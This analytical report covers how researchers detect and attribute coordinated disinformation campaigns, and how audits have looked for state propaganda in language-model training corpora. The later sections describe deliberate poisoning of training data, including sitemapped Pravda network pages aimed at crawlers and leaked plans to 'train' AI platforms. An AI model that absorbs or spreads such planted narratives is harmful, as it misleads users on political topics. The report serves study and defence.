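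Karaulny, a channel that supporters of the Kremlin reportedly bought in 2017, was the most frequent early poster for 11 of the 16 sites. But it was the first to post no more than 2.6% of any of those sites' content, so little of their coverage could have come from it.

Hanley and Durumeric call all of this possible influence and say they cannot establish whether a Telegram post caused a later article. Most of the articles they studied had a date but no time, so they could not tell whether a post or an article came first on a given day. This is a serious gap for war news, which can move from Telegram to a website in minutes.

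### Linking accounts that share together

Accounts controlled by one office may post at about the same time, in no regular order. The third method looks for pairs of accounts that repeatedly share the same item within a short time. *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods* (Giglietto, Marino and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from vera.ai, an EU-funded research project to build tools against disinformation.

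Their software, CooRTweet, needs only the account, the time and an identifier for what was shared in each post, such as a link, hashtag, sentence or image. It connects two accounts when both share the same item within a chosen window, such as 60 seconds, and counts how often they do. It then filters out weak connections, so two accounts that coincided once will usually drop out, while two that coincided on 30 different links will remain. The method is based on the assumption that people acting independently seldom coincide so often.

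Its developers tested it on a rare collection of tweets with a partial answer key. Investigators had identified 801 accounts that South Korea's National Intelligence Service ran. The results below compare CooRTweet with an earlier study of the same accounts:

| Method | Shared items required | Known accounts found | All accounts in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, retweets only | 5 | 642 (80%) | 3,626 |
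| CooRTweet, tweets and retweets | 5 | 687 (86%) | 5,042 |
| CooRTweet, tweets and retweets | 2 | 737 (92%) | 24,507 |

The project describes the last result as 92% accuracy, but the figure is recall. The looser setting found 50 more known agents and almost 19,500 other accounts. Known agents made up 14% of the network at the stricter setting and 3% at the looser one. Some of the other accounts may belong to unidentified agents, but many probably belong to ordinary users who retweeted the same popular posts.

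Giglietto and colleagues also used this approach for continuous monitoring. Between October 2023 and August 2024, an alert system that began with 1,225 suspicious accounts found 2,126 more. These included political propaganda networks and online casino promoters seeking clicks. The system stopped when Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had supplied its data. On TikTok, the researchers examined 1.26 million posts over 136 days and flagged 2,521 as coordinated, about one in 500.

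The shared item can also be a video or a soundtrack. For the 2025 German election, the project matched near-identical videos across YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. It found 78 groups of accounts in a set of 8,638 videos. The largest group had 22 members, and at least one group operated on both TikTok and YouTube. Matching soundtracks on TikTok produced much the same network as matching video descriptions, and using both revealed additional links. Matching soundtracks helps when a campaign gives each video a different caption. If a language model rewrites every post and the posts share no image, sound or link, the software has nothing identical to match.

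### Testing the inference from timing

All three methods can mistake a common source for direct influence. For example, a private mailing list might send its stories to newsletter A, which publishes them the next day, and to blog B, which publishes them after two days. B would then always follow A by one day, even though neither had heard of the other. NETINF would draw a link from A to B, and a Hawkes process would give a large weight to A's influence on B.

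Both models make only limited allowance for outside sources. NETINF's ε is a small fixed probability, so a regular pattern easily outweighs it. The Hawkes model includes outside influence in the background rate. That works for a steady level of interest, but a sudden burst from an unobserved source looks like influence from whichever observed channel posted first. Hanley and colleagues acknowledge that a Russian-language site could be more influential than any of the English-language sites they followed. Even an observed site may only be passing material on. Yahoo, which had the highest hub score across all the stories in their study, republishes articles from Reuters, the BBC and Fox News.

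Repetition rules out coincidence, but it makes a false link look stronger in the same way as a true one. If B were equally likely to publish before or after A, it would come second in 20 stories out of 20 less than once in a million tries. But the mailing list would also put B second in all 20.

Exceptions are more informative. If B publishes on its usual day even when A skips a story, A is probably not its source. If B publishes nothing whenever A publishes nothing, A is more likely to be the source, although the mailing list may have sent nothing then either. Wording can also help, since if B repeats a misprint that A introduced, B must have copied A or someone who had copied A.

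The main worry with coordination networks is that they can flag people who act together without deceiving anyone, such as fans of a singer or members of a protest movement, who also share the same posts within minutes. Comparing accounts with chance helps guard against this, but the result depends on how chance is modelled. Suppose two accounts both share the same 50 posts in a month. If each shares at a random moment of the day, the probability that they coincide within 60 seconds at least twice is about 0.2%. If both have alerts switched on and share at a random moment within ten minutes of the original post, they will coincide on nine or ten of the 50 on average. That is enough to pass the stricter threshold in the Korean test, even if their owners have never been in touch.

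A fairer comparison is with other keen followers of the same account. Accounts whose posts coincide far more often than those followers' posts deserve attention, but a similar rate probably doesn't warrant it. This comparison still cannot separate paid staff from volunteers who agree in a group chat to post at eight o'clock, because the two groups differ in who they are and whether they hide it.

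EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based research group in the vera.ai project, tries to capture that difference with a list of 50 indicators. They cover false identities and a campaign's source, reach and timing. A campaign's score is the share of indicators that an analyst finds. Operation Overload, in which pro-Russian actors flooded newsrooms with fake material to check, scored 64%. So did a campaign of more than 12,800 TikTok accounts that spread false corruption claims about a former Ukrainian defence minister. The QAnon movement's takeover of the hashtag #SaveTheChildren, which spread mostly through real believers, scored 32%.

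The order is sensible, but all three scores fall in the scale's medium band, from 25% to 75%. Every indicator counts equally, and one that an analyst lacks the data to assess lowers the score as much as an absent one. The percentage is therefore the share of warning signs found, not the probability that a campaign is organised. Three famous cases are also too few to show where a cut-off should lie.

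The remaining reply is to check links by hand, as with Metric Media's registration records, which is the most convincing method but also the slowest. At five minutes per link, checking all 37,670 links in the main NETINF network would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. In practice, analysts check the few groups that look most suspicious and leave the rest unverified.

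## How analysts connect a narrative to an actor

Attribution is a judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about who runs a campaign. Copied material often provides the first lead, but a cluster of similar passages does not by itself identify the actor. Analysts gather evidence from outside the text, such as server records and working hours, until one explanation fits much better than the others.

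### Copied memes on Instagram

On 21 October 2019 Facebook announced that it had removed 50 Instagram accounts posting about American politics. They posed as Black activists, police supporters, environmentalists, Bernie Sanders fans and Donald Trump fans, and almost half claimed to be in swing states. *The IRACopyPasta Campaign*, a report by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, describes the operation, which had published just under 75,000 posts.

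The campaign is named for a few posts that reused or recreated memes from the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian "troll farm" that targeted American voters in 2016. The same people might have gone back to their old files, but anyone who had saved the memes when they first appeared could also have posted them. Graphika called the reuse alone "insufficient grounds" for a firm attribution. The operators usually copied their text from viral posts by real Americans, so most of it did not point to the IRA.

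Facebook, which has account records that outside researchers cannot see, made the stronger link. It concluded that the operation "originated from Russia" and "showed some links" to the IRA, but it did not name the IRA as the operator.

### From a cluster to an operator

In most investigations, software finds more material that resembles what the analyst already has, and the analyst decides which of it belongs to the campaign, which changes the next search. A good example is *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content*, a 2025 investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It covers Doppelgänger, a campaign that clones newspaper websites, and Operation Undercut, which runs alongside it and spreads videos.

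The investigators collected two months of posts from X and found 10,066 with the same format, a message with four captioned images, from 9,184 accounts. The accounts averaged barely more than one post each, so searching for the images works better than following the accounts. DFRLab plotted the posts by time and saw the campaign spread one set of images across many accounts at a steady pace for about 20 hours.

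Other posts linked to fake copies of newspapers such as Le Parisien and Welt. Here an analyst can trace the links instead of studying the text. The links led through two stages of intermediate websites to a routing site, which used a key in the web address to send the reader to the right fake newspaper. The routing site and the fakes used Cloudflare, a service that makes it hard to see where a site is hosted. The second-stage sites were easier to trace and seemed to use VDSINA, a Russian hosting company registered in the United Arab Emirates.

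Another group of posts contained a single picture or video. DFRLab examined 37 of the accounts behind them and found that 25 fell into two sets. These accounts had posted identical German-language videos and images, but with different captions and hashtags, so a search for copied text would have missed the connection. Nine of the accounts had previously posted in Turkish, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian, and all switched to German at around the same time in late 2024, which nine unrelated users probably wouldn't do.

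The investigators could then search for the same videos on other platforms. They found identical ones on the meme site America's Best Pics and Videos under hashtags such as "funnymeme", and a search for three such hashtags returned 4,029 posts. People also use these hashtags for ordinary jokes, so an analyst has to sort the results again before counting them. On TikTok the investigators found 24 accounts, several with the same profile text in different languages. Their videos had more than 8 million views, but the accounts had only 14,402 followers in total. Identical Russian comments under unrelated videos suggest that the operators had inflated the figures.

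Two details indicated where the operators worked. With one exception, the TikTok accounts posted nothing on Saturdays or Sundays, and they stopped from 29 December until 8 January, when Russia celebrates New Year and Orthodox Christmas. One video dubbed into Polish briefly showed X with its menus in Russian. The operators blurred the menus in later posts.

DFRLab recognised the material as part of operations that earlier investigations had traced to sanctioned Russian companies, including the Social Design Agency and Structura. The evidence above does not identify a company on its own. Many investigations end by matching material to a known operation, so any mistake in the original attribution carries over to the new one.

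### How strong each kind of evidence is

This table lists the main kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest, although a very unusual slip in a text can be stronger evidence than a common technical trace.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The message suits a government's interests | Many people may sincerely agree with it |
| Content | Reused memes or shared misprints | Anyone can copy public material |
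| Behaviour | Posting stops for a country's holidays | Other countries may share the holidays, and operators can fake a timetable |
| Technical traces | Several fake sites use one server | Unrelated customers may use the same supplier |
| Platform records | Login details, or requests typed into a chatbot | Outsiders usually cannot check them |
| Internal or legal documents | Budgets, staff chats, court filings | Someone may have forged them, leaked them selectively or exaggerated in them |

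What matters is how much more likely the evidence would be if the suspect ran the campaign than if someone else did:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | suspect runs it) / P(evidence | someone else runs it)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a particular agency runs a network, or odds of 1 to 9. The analyst then finds reused memes, which are four times as likely if the agency runs the network as if it doesn't, so the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. Finding a shared server that is ten times as likely if the agency is responsible raises the odds to 40 to 9, or 82%. If the server instead belongs to a popular hosting company and is only twice as likely, the odds rise to 8 to 9, or 47%.

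These ratios are invented, and analysts rarely know the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so two news reports based on the same leaked file should count as one piece of evidence, as should a holiday break shared by 24 TikTok accounts.

Shared suppliers can mislead analysts about who runs an operation. The annual threat report of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), describes a network of X accounts that boosted posts from both Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. The EEAS suggests that the accounts work from a list of posts and that different customers can hire them. An analyst who took shared amplifiers as proof of a shared operator would have mistaken the two operations for one.

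### Confidence levels and categories

The meaning of "high confidence" varies. The security company Sophos uses the same confidence scale as US intelligence agencies. Its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* defines a high-confidence judgement as one based on sound argument and consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not give a probability.

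The Information Influence Attribution Framework, set out in a report that NATO hosts, sorts evidence into technical traces, behaviour and context, with the narrative counting as context. According to a summary on the website ScamWatchHQ, high confidence in this framework means at least 80% and requires independent indicators from at least two of the three categories, so a matching narrative alone could never be enough for high confidence. The framework also separates degrees of state involvement, from campaigns that a state only encourages to ones that are part of the state. The report tests the framework on Russian campaigns, mostly using data from Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, as Small Wars Journal (2026) notes. It would be useful to test the same thresholds on data from a body that is not a party to the war.

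The EEAS places channels in categories according to their tie to a state, building on an "exposure matrix" from its 2025 report. Official state channels and state-controlled outlets are open about the connection. State-linked channels hide it, but the EEAS still attributes them to the state. State-aligned channels remain unattributed, although they regularly appear alongside known state channels. In the 2026 report, the EEAS classified about 3,000 of the most active channels from 2025:

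| Category | Share of channels |
|---|---|
| Official state channels | 2.5% |
| State-controlled outlets | 7% |
| State-linked channels | 4.5% |
| State-aligned channels | 86% |

The size of the last group is uncertain because the report also gives it as 91% in its discussion of the network map. For whole incidents, the EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65% were unattributed but showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese channels.

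It is easy to read too much into the term "aligned". The EEAS map links two channels if they took part in the same incident. A paid amplifier would have many such links, but so might a sincere reader who often reposts Russian stories. The map is therefore more useful for choosing which channels to investigate than for proving who runs them. It also depends on what data analysts can get. X supplied 88% of the recorded items, which the EEAS attributes partly to easier access to its data.

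Analysts often need a name for an operation before they know who is behind it. The EEAS and the French agency VIGINUM use the term "information manipulation set" for a collection of tools, behaviours and resources that presumably comes from one actor, who may be unknown. Several campaigns can belong to one set, and several sets to one actor. EU DisinfoLab (2026) recommends this approach to raise standards of attribution, because analysts can first agree that two incidents belong together and then argue separately about who ordered them.

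VIGINUM works only from public sources. The Académie de Grenoble, a French education authority, lists VIGINUM's criteria for foreign digital interference, which include clearly inaccurate or misleading content, large-scale artificial or automated distribution, and the direct or indirect involvement of a foreign actor. That actor does not have to be a government. In March 2026, VIGINUM identified a new set targeting French municipal elections, which it called Rokh Solis. According to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*, four websites shared technical features, and accounts with signs of being fake promoted the sites on four social networks.

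A government can go further than its technical agency in attributing an operation to a state. In a report on 77 operations by Storm-1516, also known as CopyCop, VIGINUM described the group as a Russian information manipulation set. The same day, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) stated that Russia had created the group as part of its information war. Ten months later, the EEAS still listed Storm-1516 as "non-attributed" and aligned with Russia. Someone who read only one of these documents could misjudge how settled the attribution was.

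### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked documents can show how accurate such outside judgements were. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 files, dated May 2023 to April 2026, from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. The US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned the company. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans in the files for a network of media outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites that look like Wikipedia, intended to capture search traffic and influence the answers of AI chatbots.

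According to a planning document for Germany, dated 15 January, 200,000 web pages had already been created. The monthly targets were to edit 100 articles to attract search engines and to use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia, dated 14 April, was to clone Wikipedia and add invented crimes by a leading politician. Editors would watch which pages drew the most readers and insert their own narratives there.

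The reporters had to decide whether the files were genuine before using them. Most of the files have no company logo. European officials and researchers thought they were authentic because of their content and style, which partly resembled documents that the US Justice Department had released in 2024. A forger could have imitated those documents, so the resemblance is only moderate evidence that the files are genuine.

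The technical check was stronger. Screenshots in the leak showed 42 websites in the operation's content management system. Bloomberg looked them up in historical records of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and confirmed that all 42 had existed. Almost all used the same Russian internet address, which also appears in the files.

The reporters then used the plans to find three Armenian reference sites at a single internet address, with pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. One copied page, on the Armenian diaspora, lacked references to the end of the Soviet Union. The proposal had called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and one site's host was a Delaware company with an office in Turkey.

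Another clue is that news sites run by a group that works with the agency credited images to one of the three reference sites, although the same images were available on Wikipedia, Shutterstock or social media. An independent editor would have little reason to credit such an obscure source. But the three sites were registered in January, three months before the date on the Armenian proposal. They may have been a pilot or an earlier project, so they are consistent with the plan but don't prove that the agency carried it out.

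The leak also supports the EEAS's March 2026 statement, inferred from outside evidence, that Storm-1516 increasingly relied on influencers under contract. One leaked assessment attributes 10 million views to 19 "project contractors" who shared a false story that President Zelensky had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai. Bloomberg had identified the story as Storm-1516's work.

*Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal report on the same effort, created on 9 June 2025 according to its metadata. gnidaproject goes further in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, arguing that the files point to coordination between Storm-1516 and Russia's Presidential Administration. Measuring how a story performed does not show who invented it, since an agency could take credit for another group's success, but the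 reference to its own contractors is harder to explain that way.

The agency's figures deserve less trust than its methods. It put the Dubai story's total at 86 million views, while the EEAS estimates that Storm-1516 content typically gets between 5,000 and 4 million. The agency and the EEAS may be counting different things, but a contractor also has a reason to impress its clients. Baker and Bengani report the targets for AI platforms but no measured effect on any chatbot. A Wikimedia Foundation lawyer doubted that a copy of Wikipedia could last without many editors to keep it up to date. That would matter less for training data, because a crawler only needs to find a page once. The web host suspended the three Armenian sites on 9 June, about five months after they were registered.

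A leaked plan also gives analysts a narrative to search for. Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* describes plans to turn Russian-speaking Latvians against Ukrainian refugees and persuade other Latvians that opposing Russia would make them poor. Analysts could search Latvian media for both messages, but a match would not show that the agency had placed it, because Latvians can worry about the cost of a conflict on their own.

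### A covert campaign about data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a covert campaign about AI, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had produced comments and comic strips about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted this material on X.

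OpenAI identified the operation mainly from what its users typed. They wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and asked for replies in English and Chinese. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. They asked for code to automate logins on several social networks. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports about building believable accounts, keeping spares, and preventing Facebook from noticing that the accounts were coordinated. They requested insults against Chinese dissidents too, and ChatGPT refused to write some of them.

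OpenAI concludes that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The language, the VPNs and the choice of targets are together good evidence that the operators were in China. The claim about their employer and its clients is harder to assess. OpenAI shows screenshots of the posts on X but only paraphrases the work reports, so outsiders cannot check how it identified the clients from those reports.

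An analyst would have learned very little from the posts themselves. Many linked to genuine news about data centres' power use and about capacity auctions, in which power companies are paid to have supply ready for periods of high demand. One hashtag, #datacentersuccess, is an odd choice for posts attacking data centres and could have helped an analyst find more of them, but it is not evidence of a link to China. An analyst with access to X might also have noticed that the accounts looked fake, while someone with only the text would have seen a common complaint about energy prices.

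The complaint was part of wider opposition to data centres. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026) cites a national survey from June and July 2026, published by the University of Pennsylvania, in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in March.

Suppose that every covert post about data centres opposed them and that 61% of genuine posts did too. Opposition would be only about 1.6 times (1/0.61) as likely in a covert post as in a genuine one. If 1 in 1,000 of all posts on the subject were covert, about 1.6 in 1,000 of the opposing posts would be. The 61% comes from a survey that asked about local building rather than electricity bills, and survey respondents are not the same as people who post, but the ratio would stay small for any widely held view.

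OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reports that the campaign does not appear to have been effective. It is therefore a poor explanation for the 12-point rise in opposition.

The same OpenAI report covers a second group, "Tech and Tariffs", which criticised American trade policy. One user described the group's accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI judged that the group probably supported the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution it belonged to. OpenAI rated the campaign Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Category One means that the activity stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own network.

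OpenAI then tried to connect the group to other accounts on X, which had falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen. None of those accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. But they repeatedly reposted the first group's material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI thought the two groups were probably part of one network.

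An account in the "Tech and Tariffs" group also shared images of the Philippine president that had appeared in an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Graphika had reached a similar conclusion about the reused Russian memes seven years earlier.

### Disputed attributions

Independent researchers considered the data-centre report's evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report's finding echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees people who oppose them.

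OpenAI answers part of this criticism in its own text. It calls the debate legitimate, says that the operators exploited existing concerns, and does not suggest that they shifted public opinion. A reader can accept that a team in China wrote these posts and still reject the idea that China is behind the opposition. The failure of one campaign also does not rule out others, and Novaknown mentions that Axios reported a separate cluster of accounts on X in late August.

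An older dispute concerns Hamilton 68, a dashboard launched in 2017 by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund. It tracked what some 600 Twitter accounts were promoting. The group linked these accounts to Russian influence efforts but did not publish the list, and many journalists described the accounts as Russian bots. In 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails from Twitter staff who had reconstructed the list. The staff objected that it included real people with no evident tie to Russia.

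The Alliance replied that it had never claimed Russia controlled all the accounts, that some belonged to people who spread Russian messages without knowing it, and that the media had misdescribed the dashboard. The reply is consistent with the group's own wording. But the group kept the list secret, so outsiders couldn't check which accounts Russia controlled, and its single total encouraged readers to treat all the accounts alike. The EEAS category of "state-aligned" channels could cause the same confusion.

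Correctly naming a company involved in an operation may not settle who is responsible for it. The flyingpenguin blog post *Viginum Just Wrote a Sales Brochure for Blackcore Disinformation* criticises a VIGINUM investigation that led to legally registered companies in Sweden and the UK, with named directors. The post argues that a director can say the company only sells marketing software, while the fake accounts and websites have already disappeared. It is an opinion piece, but the problem is real for any operation that hires contractors, because identifying the contractor may leave the client unknown.

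Few published studies seem to measure how often analysts agree on an attribution. The two assistants who read matched pairs for Waight, Yang and colleagues sometimes disagreed even on the easier question of whether shared wording showed copying. Analysts would probably agree less often about who ordered a campaign, particularly if they had access to different records.

Tests of software as an assistant seem equally scarce for influence operations, though researchers have tried it on cyberattacks. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) studied an attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. They traced how attributions by Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike changed over time, and adopted the conclusion of technical and intelligence reports that a unit of Russian military intelligence was responsible, before applying machine learning to the case. A test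 like this can show whether software reaches the answer investigators already accept, but not whether it would have found that answer before they did. Analysts can also compare the code in malicious software with code from earlier attacks, while a two-line comment about electricity bills contains no similar evidence.

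## Audits that looked for known propaganda in training corpora

Once analysts have attributed a campaign, they can use its articles and web addresses as reference text to match against other documents. Three audits from 2026 used this approach to look for known propaganda in the web text that developers use to build training corpora. One team matched wording, another looked for pages from known networks and tried to get a model to recite them, and a third matched web addresses.

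### Chinese state media in CulturaX

In a 2026 Nature paper, Waight and colleagues used shared five-grams to search CulturaX, an open multilingual collection of training text that combines five web-crawl datasets. It has 189.5 million documents in Chinese. Commercial developers don't disclose their own corpora, so an open one is the best available substitute.

The reference text consisted of two sets of articles. The first set was newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted, which the researchers had identified with the help of leaked directives. The second came from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software first split each document into words and then into five-grams. A document counted as a match if its cosine similarity to either set reached 0.2.

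*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a web page that accompanies the paper, reports 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. The rate was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and it peaked at 24% for terms connected with plenums, the meetings of the Party's Central Committee. A model that learns about Party politics from Chinese web text therefore gets a much higher share of official wording than the 1.64% average.

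Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of CulturaX that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because they count official wording wherever it appears, even in part of a page, but count Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. Wikipedia's share is also only about 0.04%, so a large multiple of it can still be a small part of the corpus.

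Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains. A search limited to those domains would have missed the other 2.7 million or so. A match doesn't show that a page supports the government, because a page criticizing it could reach the threshold by quoting a long passage from a Party statement.

### Testing what commercial models remember

Finding the text in an open corpus doesn't show that a commercial model was trained on it, so Waight and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce it, using a method they describe in *Memorization Evidence*. They used LASSO, a statistical technique, to select the 20-word phrases that best distinguished state media from general web text in CulturaX. They took 1,000 phrases typical of state media and, as a control, 1,000 typical of the web text.

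Each model received the first half of a phrase and had to continue it. The researchers set the model to give its most likely continuation, then measured the spelling distance between its answer and the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4, which allows up to seven edits for a 20-character ending. They left refusals out of the calculation.

The five models in the paper, versions of GPT and Claude from 2024 or earlier, completed between 3% and 10% of the state media phrases. These rates matched or exceeded those for general web text. Since the models almost certainly learned from ordinary Chinese web pages, they probably also learned from text containing these phrases.

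The test cannot identify which documents a model was trained on. Official slogans have fixed wording and recur in speeches, textbooks and foreign reporting, so a model could have learned a phrase without training on a state newspaper. Some phrase endings may also be easy to guess. Researchers could estimate how much guessing contributes by testing a model on phrases that officials coined after its training ended.

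The team later repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found higher rates. Changes to the test may explain part of the increase. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the software now looked for the best match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers gave more chances for a match. The team also told the newer models to continue the text without comment. The comparison between state media and general phrases is more reliable, because each model completed both kinds under the same conditions.

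### Training a model on state news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They chose it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to Fortune (2026). They trained separate versions on scripted news, on other news from state-controlled outlets, and on general Chinese text from CulturaX.

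GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of a baseline model that had no additional pretraining. The two answers were presented in random order, and GPT-4o judged which was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that after additional pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese-language questions about China in roughly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. CulturaX contains about 480 times as many matching documents.

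Among the controls, other state news also made the answers more favourable, but less so than scripted news, and general Chinese text had the smallest effect. Some of the change therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, perhaps because ordinary Chinese web text already contains official wording and little criticism. The rest seems to depend on the content of the state articles. The effect also spread to other languages, especially Japanese and Chinese in traditional characters, which share many written characters with the training text.

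In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, researchers asked a model and a retrained version of it, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model's answer was yes, while the retrained model's answer was no and described the country's socialist system as a form of democracy.

They also explain why the experiment may overstate the effect. Recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones, and here the state articles came last, whereas in a normal pretraining run they would be mixed with everything else. The 80% figure is the share of comparisons that favoured the retrained model, so a slightly warmer tone counts the same as a complete reversal.

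Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions the result was close to chance, so the model was not simply more polite in Chinese.

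The researchers then compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. Models gave answers more favourable to those in power when asked in the local language, and the gap was larger where the press was less free. This correlation could also arise because developers' later training works differently in different languages, or because a model adjusts its answer to what it expects local readers to believe. But the pattern fits the results of the Llama experiment, where the researchers controlled the training text.

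A government that controls its newspapers for domestic reasons also changes the text from which models learn, even if it isn't trying to influence AI. Waight and colleagues say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, they consider it unclear whether future models will be more or less sensitive to text shaped by government control.

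### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network, by contrast, may have been designed partly for machines. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes the network's history in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network started in April 2022. VIGINUM exposed it, under the name Portal Kombat, in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administered it.

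The sites seem to have very few readers. One English site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. But the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles a year. It suspected that the operators wanted to influence language models, which it called "LLM grooming".

Some evidence suggests that Russian propagandists have this aim. John Mark Dougan, an American who works with them in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Social Design Agency's leaked plans also set targets for influencing AI platforms. These statements show that others in the same business have this ambition, but they don't establish what the people running the Pravda sites intended. A site built to improve search rankings, or to impress whoever pays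 for it, could also publish huge amounts and have few readers.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, examines whether the network's articles had reached Common Crawl. The investigators could search for them because another research group, CheckFirst, maintains a database of the network's output. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

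The network's sites make their pages easy to collect by publishing a sitemap, which lists the pages, and pointing crawlers to it. Common Crawl also began visiting more often in late 2024, probably because its software had started to rate the domain as more important.

DFRLab concludes that this concentration "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count alone doesn't support such confidence. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single release of two billion pages, they would make up only one page in 50,000. They would make up a much larger share of the pages about an obscure Ukrainian village, and they would be most likely to affect a model's answers on topics like that.

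### Asking a model to finish an article

DFRLab also checked whether any model had learned from such pages by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. A base model has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, so it tends to continue a text rather than comment on it. If it produces the rest of the article almost word for word, the article or a copy was very probably in its training data.

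The test could not be used to assess the Pravda network. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared. DFRLab tried older material instead:

| Source | What Common Crawl held | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
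| Reliable Russian News, a site in the Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 archived pages | No recognisable text |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Page shells without article text | No recognisable text |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some firms' phone numbers and addresses |

Common Crawl missed the Glassbridge network's news articles because the pages load them with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it and does not run the code, so it stores the page without the article. It did capture the network's press releases, which were part of the page itself. One promoted a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War. That release had also appeared on PR Newswire, a large distribution service, so the model may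 have learned it there.

The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because models usually memorise only text they have seen many times. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, or it may have trained on each of them once, leaving nothing this test could detect. DFRLab takes the result as a sign that pages in Common Crawl don't always reach a model. That is true, but the test can't show it. Although a successful recitation is good evidence that a model trained on a text, a failed one is very weak evidence that it didn't.

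A model can also memorise an article without presenting its claims as true. Llama could reproduce RT's claims about laboratories when given the opening sentence, but this doesn't show how it would answer a question about them. Its training data may have included many articles that debunked the story too.

### Between the crawl and the model

Each developer filters a crawl differently before training on it, so an auditor with access only to the crawl cannot tell which pages were used to train a model.

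In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network, and then searched Nemotron, a filtered collection from NVIDIA. He found 21,998 documents from those domains in Nemotron's high-quality section, or 30 per million, compared with two per million in the low-quality section. He suggests that quality filters struggle to recognise subtle propaganda.

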